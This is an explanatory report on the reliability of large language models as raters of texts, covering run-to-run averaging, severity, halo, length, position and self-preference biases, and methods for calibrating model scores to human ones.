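A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. If r₁ is the correlation for a single run, the correlation for the mean of k runs is therefore

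rₖ = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ICC)).

As the number of runs increases, the correlation between the model's average score and human scores approaches r₁/√ICC, where r₁ is the correlation for a single run. The table gives examples for r₁ = 0.50. Its middle column uses the ICC of 0.58 that Yagubyan found for GPT-4o-mini.

| Number of runs | ICC = 0.30 | ICC = 0.58 | ICC = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
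| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Endless | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

With an ICC of 0.58, five runs provide almost three quarters of the possible gain in correlation, and going from 10 runs to 30 adds less than 0.02. With an ICC of 0.90, extra runs can raise the correlation by only about 5%, however many are added. A user who has tested how much the ratings vary can therefore work out whether more runs are worth the cost before scoring all the texts.

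The formula compares averages with single runs at the same temperature. A score at temperature 0 is not a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the gain from replacing it with an average may be smaller or larger than the formula predicts. The formula is also meant for Pearson correlations, while Thelwall's studies report rank correlations, so it describes their results only roughly. Used as a rough guide, it gives an ICC of about 0.30 for the increase from 0.38 to 0.67 on the 51 articles, and about 0.58 for the increase from 0.400 to 0.523 over 58 prompts, although the wording also changed between runs in the second case.

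Averaging repeated scores helps little when the scores hardly vary. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, Thelwall (2025) had Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) score 104,187 REF articles five times each. The five scores were identical for 95.7% of the articles, and averaging them raised the correlation with the proxy by at most 2%. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the five scores were identical for only 45% of the articles, and averaging raised the correlation by 8%. These gains correspond to ICCs of about 0.95 and 0.82 under the formula.

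Thelwall concluded that averaging does not help every model. However, *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) later found that the mean of five scores had a higher correlation than a single score in all 16 comparisons, which included Gemma models. The results are compatible, because the formula predicts at least a small gain whenever the scores vary. The 16 comparisons used the same articles, so they are not independent, and they don't show that the gain is always worth five times the price.

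When a model keeps giving the same score, rewording the prompt can be more useful than repeating it. In the study with 58 prompts, averaging ten Gemma scores from a single wording gave a correlation of 0.348 for one set of prompts. Averaging ten scores from different wordings in the same set gave 0.373. Allowing fractional scores also made Gemma's scores vary more, with a slightly higher correlation of 0.377. But fractional scores made GPT-4.1-mini's results worse, so a user should test them first.

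Averaging can also protect individual writers from the effect of one unusual run, even when it barely improves the overall correlation. If an essay's scores have a standard deviation of 0.60 points between runs, the mean of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.27.

### When the average is steady but wrong

In one part of Thelwall and Yaghi's study of peer review, averaging repeated runs could help little because GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly varied. The model reviewed 250 articles submitted to F1000Research, a publisher that posts its reviews online. Reviewers there can approve an article (which the researchers counted as 1), approve it with reservations (0.5) or reject it (0). The researchers chose articles so that the average human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o-mini received the full texts, its average over 30 runs was exactly 0.5 for 244 of the 250 articles, and its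 correlation with the human reviewers was 0.09.

The results were better for 250 papers submitted to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score papers from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o-mini was given the full texts, the averages of its 30 scores per paper correlated with the reviewers' averages at 0.46. But the model's scores averaged 8.04, compared with 5.66 for the reviewers. Of the 38 papers that the reviewers scored at about 2 or 3, the model gave 30 an average above 7.5.

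The model's averages were also bunched, with 212 of the 250 papers between 7.5 and 8.5, so subtracting a constant from every score would not have been enough to match the reviewers. Averaging 30 runs had already removed most of the random variation. Another 30 would have left the average near 8.0, because the model consistently overrated the papers.

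## Finding errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging removes only the part of a rating error that changes from run to run. If a model's average score for a text is b points away from the right score, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the mean of k runs is

b² + σ²/k.

With b = 1 and σ = 0.6, this is 1.36 for one run and 1.07 for five, and it never falls below 1 however many runs are averaged. If σ were 0, the model would give a text the same rating on every run, and that rating would always be wrong by one point.

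*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found this pattern in two small open-weight models, Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). Each scored 300 replies from a much weaker model three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave 97.3% of the replies the same score all three times, and Qwen 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score of nine human raters was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, and their scores were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points too high, respectively. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these errors, since the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is remarkably high for answers to open-ended questions.

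A user can look for a consistent error by comparing the model's scores with human scores, another model's scores, or the model's own scores for an altered version of the text. Repeating the same request will not reveal it.

### An audit of 12 models

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 is an unusually thorough search for such errors in essay scoring. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses, fixing them before collecting the data. The audit used 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from four sets in the ASAP competition. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored each essay at least three times, although one model became unavailable before the English part. The model calls cost about $460 in total.

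The panel included no OpenAI model. The audit therefore shows which errors to look for in GPT-4, but not how large they were.

The human scores also differed in quality. Two trained raters independently scored each English essay. The Portuguese essays came from websites that correct students' practice work, with one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave them. These scores are a weak reference, and some of the disagreement between them and the models' scores may be due to errors in the human scoring.

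### Severity

A researcher can test for severity by subtracting the human score from the model's score for each text and averaging the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, the average over 50 texts has a standard error of 0.14 points, so even a small sample will reveal a large error.

On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's panel averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows six of the models.

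| Model | Average difference from human scores | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A user choosing a model by correlation would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points lower than the human reference. QWK is sensitive to severity, but it would not have revealed the problem either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same QWK even though their average scores are 91 points apart.

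The weak human reference scores affect the correlations and the zero point, but not the 219-point spread between models, because all the models scored the same essays. The spread averages about 44 points on each of the five criteria, slightly more than one step on the official scale.

All 11 remaining models gave the English essays lower scores than the trained raters did, on all four sets. The gap between the harshest and the mildest model was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set, while the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1%. The earlier paraphrase test showed that the order of the models on these essays depended on the wording of the prompt.

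More runs or a lower temperature would not have helped much. At temperature 0, the models' average scores on the Portuguese essays changed by no more than 9 points. Run-to-run noise made up only 7.8% of the variance in scores, while lasting differences in severity made up 16.7% and lasting disagreements between models about particular essays made up 14.3%. On three of the four English sets, even the best model, with three runs averaged, had a larger root mean squared error than the two trained raters had with each other.

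Correcting for severity did not clearly change the models' ranking by QWK, though the test could only have detected reversals larger than about 0.11. Using a sample of human-scored essays to adjust a model's scores can remove much of the average error, but severity can change with the essays, the rubric and the model version.

The error can also go in either direction, so a user can't assume that a model is generally lenient or harsh. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 92 argumentative essays by Korean ninth-graders higher than trained raters did. GPT-4o-mini also overrated conference papers, as described above, but the original GPT-4 marked the dental students' injury essays too low.

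### Score compression and regression to the mean

The simplest check for score compression is to compare the standard deviations of the model's scores and the human scores. In the study of Korean essays, all three systems' scores varied less than the human scores. But some of the variation in human scores is noise. If two people's scores correlate at r, a model that gave every text its true score would have a standard deviation only √r times one person's, or 79% for r = 0.62. Noise can't easily explain a larger gap than that. In Lundgren's study, GPT-4's grades had at most 55% of the teachers' standard deviation, which noise would explain only if two teachers' grades correlated at about 0.30.

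A more informative check is whether the model overrates weak texts and underrates strong ones. Noise can mislead more seriously here because of regression to the mean, the tendency of texts picked for an extreme score to get a less extreme one when someone else scores them. Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 3, but a human rater mistakenly gives 20 of them a 2 and another 20 a 4. A perfect model would give every essay a 3, so it would seem to overrate the first 20 and underrate the other 20.

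| First rater's score | Essays | Model's score | Model minus first rater | Second rater's average | Model minus second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The first rater's errors alone make the model seem to score weak writers too high and strong ones too low. The solution is to group the essays by one person's scores and compare the model's scores with those of a second person, whose errors are unrelated to the grouping.

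In Sunkavalli's Portuguese results, the models' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below on the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. With only one human score per essay, nobody can tell how much of the difference it explains, and Sunkavalli treats the figures as upper bounds.

The comparison with a second rater was fairer for the English essays. A negative slope in the table means that the models' scores fell further below the second rater's as essay quality rose.

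| ASAP set | Width of the scale | Median slope across the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | −0.72 | Compression in all 11 models |
| 2 | Not stated | Not stated | No compression |
| 7 | 12 points | −3.28 | Compression in all 11 models |
| 8 | 25 points | +2.04 | The reverse of compression |

The same models therefore compressed scores on some tasks and stretched them on another. A negative slope can mean that a model uses too little of the scale, but a model that used every score and often confused good essays with bad ones would also have a negative slope. A user should therefore look at the standard deviations as well.

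The original GPT-4 left much of a long scale unused. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) rate the SummEval news summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the scores were between 70 and 100, and hardly any were below 60. The models also gave round numbers such as 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92. A histogram of the scores is enough to reveal both patterns.

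GPT-4's ratings matched the experts' most closely on a ten-point scale. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.428 on that scale, compared with 0.339 on a five-point scale and 0.383 on the 100-point scale.

### Halo

Halo makes scores for separate criteria rise and fall together more than they should. When GPT-4 rated all four SummEval criteria in one reply, its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. GPT-4's second score therefore added almost no information to the first, although a summary can be well organized and still get the facts wrong.

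The gap between 0.979 and 0.315 probably exaggerates the halo effect. The experts gave most summaries full marks for consistency, so their consistency scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other scores. But Stureborg and colleagues also varied where coherence appeared in the list of criteria. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it rated coherence first and 0.368 when it rated it last, which suggests that its earlier scores influenced its coherence score.

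Some correlation between criteria is legitimate, because good writers tend to do well on several at once. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, subtracted the scores predicted from these estimates from the actual scores, and measured how far the remainders correlated across criteria. This measures halo better than the raw correlation does, but it proved fragile.

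In the pre-registered comparison, the models' halo averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.148 for trained raters on ASAP sets 7 and 8. The difference was slightly more than the 0.10 that Sunkavalli had required, but the comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, the result reversed.

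| ASAP set | Median halo of the models (range) | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set. However, the human figures had risen from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 only because the calculation now included the models. Sunkavalli also ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as open. Claims that models show more or less halo than people are unreliable if the two figures come from different rubrics or separate calculations.

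The evidence on reducing halo is clearer, because it comes from comparing each model with itself. When six cheaper models scored each criterion of 125 Portuguese essays in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six models. A user can run the same test on GPT-4's successors without human scores. If the correlation between two criteria drops sharply when the model scores them separately, the model was blending them when it scored both in one reply.

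### Length, bold claims and familiar wording

A rater may also reward features of a text that have little to do with its quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges favor longer summaries. Four open-weight models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the time, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. After the models revised their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer one won 57% of the time.

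The fall shows that length, or something that goes with it, strongly affected the verdicts. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since a longer summary can contain more of the important facts, and nobody collected human preferences to compare with the verdicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites clearer evidence of error from an experiment in which long answers to medical questions still received high scores after researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

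Models can reward length less than people do, as Rangel and Davalos found on American school essays. The useful test is therefore to plot the model's score minus the human score against the number of words. A rising line means the model rewards length more than the human raters do.

The effect of bold wording is harder to separate from that of quality. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of about 99,000 REF articles for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt". The 17.5% of abstracts with such a phrase received higher scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on the four-point scale, depending on the broad field. These articles also tended to rank higher by the models' scores than by their departments' average scores. But some of them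 may have been more original than the rest of their department's work, so this doesn't establish that the phrases raised the scores.

Testing whether wording affects a rating requires rewriting the text. Kousha and Thelwall cite an experiment in which two language models rewrote 120 conference papers to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers. Assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious ones lower, though the size of the difference varied by reviewer. In another experiment they cite, GPT-4o mini scored identical manuscripts lower when they carried the names of less prestigious institutions.

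A user can do the same with about 30 texts by changing only the tone, having a colleague confirm that the content has not changed, and scoring both versions several times. If the average change in score is much larger than run-to-run noise would produce, the model is responding to the tone.

The original GPT-4 also favored text that is easy for a language model to predict. Stureborg and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the words well. They calculated it with an earlier OpenAI model.

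| Average perplexity | Coherence score of 2 | Coherence score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, scored by GPT-4 | 8.15 | 5.34 |
| Summaries, scored by experts | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Source articles, scored by GPT-4 | 8.32 | 6.51 |
| Source articles, scored by experts | 7.67 | 7.63 |

Predictable summaries may simply be better written, and the experts also score them slightly higher. GPT-4's coherence scores also vary with how predictable the source article was, which is stronger evidence of bias because the article's predictability should not affect the summary's coherence. The experts' scores show no such link. If GPT-4 reacted to student essays in the same way, it would have underrated original or unidiomatic writing, though this study did not test essays.

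### The order of two texts

Swapping two texts and asking again tests whether their order affects a model's comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, where GPT-4 compared the replies of two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its reply came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the replies changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, even though the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. When Vicuna faced a much weaker chatbot, it won 92.5% of the comparisons in either position, and only four verdicts changed.

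Order therefore matters most when the texts are close in quality, which is also when a user most needs the judge. A verdict that changes when the order is swapped does not alone prove that the judge prefers a position, because random noise changes verdicts too. With noise alone, the judge would pick the text shown first in both orders about as often as it picks the text shown second in both orders. If it does one much more often than the other, it prefers that position.

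Wang and colleagues recommend scoring the replies in both orders and averaging the scores. When they also asked GPT-4 for an explanation first and sampled three times per order, its agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from 52.7% to 62.5%. But six samples without the systematic swap cost the same and reached 60.9%, so the swap itself added agreement on little more than one question in 80. Averaging both orders stops either reply from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't help GPT-4 tell which reply is better.

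Later models have the same weakness, and the position they favor depends on the prompt's layout. When Zarei and colleagues made the judges choose a winner between summaries of similar length, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. With the article after the two summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in both orders 3.5 times as often as it chose the first position in both, and GPT-5-mini did so 4.8 times as often. With the article before the summaries, most judges switched to favoring the first position. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article; the exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

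Letting the judges answer "equal" and making them reflect on each criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Some of this reduction comes from judges no longer picking a winner, since "equal" in both orders counts as consistent. This still helps users who would otherwise act on an arbitrary verdict.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first reply on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29, a weaker preference that was not statistically significant. But Yagubyan counts reply A as the first, although the order changed between trials, so these majorities may partly reflect a preference for one chatbot's replies.

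### The model's own writing

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To separate these explanations, Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models each answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. They compared the place each model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it. The averages below are calculated from their published figures, with 1 as the best place and 8 as the worst.

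| Model | Place given by itself | Place given by the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Counting wins would have hidden this for Qwen 3.5, which ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of its competitors, while the other judges ranked them even lower. The differences also can't be used to rank the judges fairly. Claude Opus 5, for example, had little room to show a larger difference because the other models already ranked its answers near the top.

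The judges favored their own answers slightly less when told who had written each one, so hiding the names does not prevent this bias. The models may prefer their own answers because those answers match their style or standards. The researchers had not finished checking the rankings with physicians, so the study shows that the judges differ but not which is right.

Other studies found less self-preference, or the opposite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, none from OpenAI, on pairs of replies that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight models favored their own replies, nine favored other models' replies, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in both orders of presentation 74.1% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time.

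Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a given reply when both replies came from other models. This corrects for how decisive the judge is, but not for which features it prefers in a reply. A judge that rates bulleted lists highly and also writes them would still seem to favor its own replies.

A judge that cannot solve a mathematics problem may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't see the mistake, which can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using stand-ins of similar ability, and measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99% on average. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for themselves.

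There is less evidence for the original GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found that it scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those by freelance writers, and Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues that found significant self-preference in GPT-4. That study also found that models rated predictable text more highly than people did. Since a model's own text is usually predictable to it, this may explain part of the self-preference.

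A model's preference for its own text does the most harm when that text is the worse one, and even recent models' work can fall short of a professional's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Anyone who uses a model to choose between its own draft and a person's should have people judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who wrote which.

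## Calibrating GPT-4's ratings to human scores

Calibration adjusts a model's scores to the human scale, using a sample of texts that people have also scored. It can remove most of a consistent tendency to score too low or too high and spread out scores that are bunched together. On the dental students' injury essays, for example, removing the original GPT-4's average error would have raised QWK from 0.38 to about 0.60. The formulas below work for any rater, but the studies that tested them used other models, so the likely gain for GPT-4 is uncertain.

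### Drawing and using the anchor set

The texts that people score for calibration form the anchor set. The user should draw them at random from the texts GPT-4 will rate, because a correction fitted to unusual texts may not suit the rest. The human raters should use the same rubric as GPT-4 and not see its scores, which could influence theirs. GPT-4 should rate the anchor texts with the final prompt, model snapshot and settings.

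The user then fits the correction on one part of the anchor set, say 100 texts out of 150, and measures the remaining error on the other 50. One split of a small set gives only a rough estimate of that error, so Sunkavalli repeated the split 200 times and averaged the results. After choosing a method, the user can refit it on all the anchors.

A correction fitted to one assignment may not work for another. In Sunkavalli's audit, the severity of individual models changed by up to 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and English essays. A model update also requires a new calibration.

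### Four ways to correct a score

Let x be GPT-4's score for a text and y the corrected score. In the anchor set, GPT-4's scores have mean Mx and standard deviation Sx, the human scores have mean Mh and standard deviation Sh, and the two sets of scores correlate at r. The simplest correction subtracts the mean offset:

y = x − (Mx − Mh)

Linear equating also gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ones:

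y = Mh + (Sh/Sx) × (x − Mx)

Regression predicts the human score from GPT-4's score:

y = Mh + r × (Sh/Sx) × (x − Mx)

Equipercentile mapping matches ranks instead of means and spreads. If Fx(x) is the share of anchor texts that GPT-4 scored x or lower, and Fh is the same function for the human scores, then

y = Fh⁻¹(Fx(x)).

For instance, if 70% of the anchors have a GPT-4 score of 4 or lower and 70% have a human score of 3 or lower, a GPT-4 score of 4 becomes a 3.

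Suppose human scores on a six-point scale average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. GPT-4's scores, each the mean of several runs, average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and r is 0.6. The table shows how the first three corrections change the scores of two texts, and gives the overall results.

| Correction | Text scored 1.9 | Text scored 5.1 | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | QWK |
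|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Mean offset | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Linear equating | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Regression | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 scored the second text two standard deviations above its own average. With a correlation of 0.6, people give such texts an average score of 4.2, which is only 1.2 standard deviations above the human average. Regression also gives the text a 4.2, and no other straight-line correction has a lower squared error. Because the correlation is 0.6, the regression scores have only 0.6 times the spread of the human scores. If the scores are roughly normal, people give about 230 essays in 10,000 a score of 5.0 or higher, while regression gives such a score to about four.

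Linear equating gives GPT-4's scores the same spread as the human scores, so about as many essays score 5.0 or higher as when humans rate them. But many of these are not the essays that humans scored that high, which is why the average error is larger than with regression. Regression is therefore better for estimating the score a person would have given each text, while equating makes more sense when the scores have to fit grade boundaries set for human marks.

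Of all straight-line corrections, linear equating gives the highest QWK, which equals the correlation. When Lundgren put reference papers in the prompt, GPT-4's grades for master's papers correlated at 0.43 with the teachers' grades, so none of the first three corrections could have brought QWK close to the usual threshold of 0.70. Checking the correlation first can save a user from fitting a correction that can't be good enough.

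Equipercentile mapping can correct an offset that changes along the scale, such as when a model overrates weak essays and underrates strong ones. It needs more anchors than the other methods because it estimates the correction for each part of the scale from the few texts that fall there.

Isotonic regression, another flexible method, fits the rising curve with the smallest squared error. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to calibrate three judge models with expert-panel scores of 300 diagnoses by language models and 30 from the hospital ward. The calibration removed the average offset but squeezed the scores into a narrower range. The paper attributes this to the correction raising all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5. The narrowing that any regression produces may also have contributed.

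### What calibration achieved in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The errors in the table are averages over the 12 models in the audit, on essays not used to fit the corrections.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
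| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180. The uncorrected models did worse than that, and the best correction did only about 14% better. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the human scores.

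The method that Sunkavalli calls linear equating was probably closer to regression. The models' correlations with the human scores averaged just over 0.5, so regression should give an error of about 154, and true linear equating an error between 175 and 180. Sunkavalli attributes equipercentile mapping's poor result, an error of 178, to overfitting, but any method that restores the spread of the human scores would produce about the same error here.

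Calibration helped most with pass/fail decisions. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models. Another 1% failed on their human scores but passed on Nova Lite's. After an offset correction with 100 anchors, these figures were 10% and 16%. That still left 26% of the essays with the wrong result, and the method labeled linear equating did no better. Sunkavalli concludes that even after calibration, none of the models should decide on its own who passes.

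### How many anchors are enough

Ten anchors achieved more than three quarters of the improvement that 100 did, and a short formula explains why. If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error for a new text after an offset correction from n anchors is

s² × (1 + 1/n).

With s at 159.6 points, the formula gives errors of 167 points for 10 anchors, 162 for 30 and 160 for 100, which match the audit's figures. Adding more anchors cannot reduce the error below s.

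The offset is uncertain by about s/√n, which is 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100. This error is the same for every text, so averaging the scores of a whole class doesn't reduce it. For a pass mark or a comparison of averages, 100 anchors are therefore much better than 10, even though the errors for individual essays are nearly the same with either number.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, also found that 100 to 200 anchors were usually enough. They calibrated GPT-5 and three other judges on five collections of texts with five-point ratings, adding human scores gradually. The typical error was about 9% above the lowest in the same run when they stopped at 100 anchors, and 5% to 6% above it at 200. Stopping rules based on the error did worse than either fixed number.

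Even fewer texts may be enough to show that an offset exists. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) looked for the smallest sample that would reveal one, using Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight models in 200 combinations of model, criterion, prompt and set of essays. The median sample needed was 10 essays for one of their three datasets and five for the other two. Five was the smallest they tried, and confidence intervals from so few essays tend to be too narrow, so scoring more would be safer. The most essays needed for any combination was 1,460, to detect an offset of about 0.05 points, which would hardly be worth correcting.

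Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets with small human-scored samples but don't report corrected scores. The effect can be estimated from the QWK formula. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale, with a QWK of 0.20. Removing that offset would raise QWK to about 0.49. On another dataset, its content scores were only 0.18 points too high, and removing the offset would raise QWK from 0.39 to 0.40. Each criterion needs its own correction, and for some criteria the correction will barely improve agreement with human scores.

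### Disagreement about which texts are better

Calibration cannot fix disagreement about which texts are better. If GPT-4 gives essay A a 5 and essay B a 3 while people give A a 3 and B a 5, subtracting a constant from GPT-4's scores still leaves A ahead. Linear equating and equipercentile mapping never reverse the order of two texts either, and neither does regression if the correlation is positive.

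Subasic and colleagues used a form of equipercentile mapping to reduce the typical absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. But the median rank correlation with human scores, across all methods and datasets, was 0.494 before and after calibration. Their favorable result for equipercentile mapping seems to conflict with the audit. One reason may be that they measured absolute errors, while the audit used squared errors, which give large errors more weight.

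They also found that no method worked well on a dataset where each task had its own rubric. A score of 4 may be too generous under one rubric and too strict under another, so a single correction can't fix both.

A correction can change the order of the texts only if it uses information that the model's overall score doesn't contain. Rangel and Davalos added essay length when they calibrated scores for the American school essays. They averaged the scores of the three best models, combined this average with the logarithm of the word count in a regression, and chose five cut-points to turn the result into a score from 1 to 6. The table shows their results on new essays after they calibrated the scores with 100 human-scored essays.

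| Method | QWK | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that also got a 5 or 6 | Essays two or more points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

Applying cut-points to a single model's scores spread them over the whole scale but produced many large errors. The model gave only whole numbers, so every essay it rated 4 received the same new score, whether human raters had given it a 3 or a 6. Subtracting a constant would not have helped either, because the model's scores were too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones.

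The combination with length slightly exceeded the QWK of 0.745 between human raters, and it reached 0.716 with only 25 human-scored essays. On essay topics not used in the calibration, it averaged 0.74, but it did worse than the uncalibrated model on the topic with the longest essays.

Much of this gain comes from imitating the human raters' preference for long essays, which may not reflect quality. Students who learned about the formula could raise their scores by padding their essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions that matter to students. They suggest reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, so readers can see how much the model adds.

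### Learning from several rubric answers

The model's answers to more specific questions about the text are a better source of extra information. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations between a chatbot and someone seeking computer help. Eight concerned qualities such as conciseness and the use of sources, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be on a scale from 1 to 4. They recorded the probability of every possible answer to each question, then trained a small neural network to predict each human judge's score from these probabilities. Some of the network's settings were common to all judges and others were specific to each.

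Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 human ratings of simulated conversations, then tested it on 223 conversations with real people, who each rated their own conversations.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score for every conversation | 0.82 | None |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated satisfaction score | 0.78 | 0.21 |
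| All nine answers, without judge-specific settings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, with judge-specific settings | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Calibrating only the satisfaction score barely improved on giving every conversation the average score, while using all nine answers helped much more. But the size of the improvement is doubtful, because the error and the correlation in the last row are hard to reconcile. A correlation of 0.35 can normally bring the error only about 6% below that of the best constant score, yet the reported error is almost 50% below the constant's. A change in average satisfaction between the simulated and real conversations might explain this, but the paper's results on the simulated conversations alone show the same mismatch. Until someone explains it, it is safer to conclude that the correlation rose from very low to low.

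When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the judges' own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The questions were therefore useful, but GPT-3.5 answered them differently from the judges. GPT-4 might have done better, but they did not test it.

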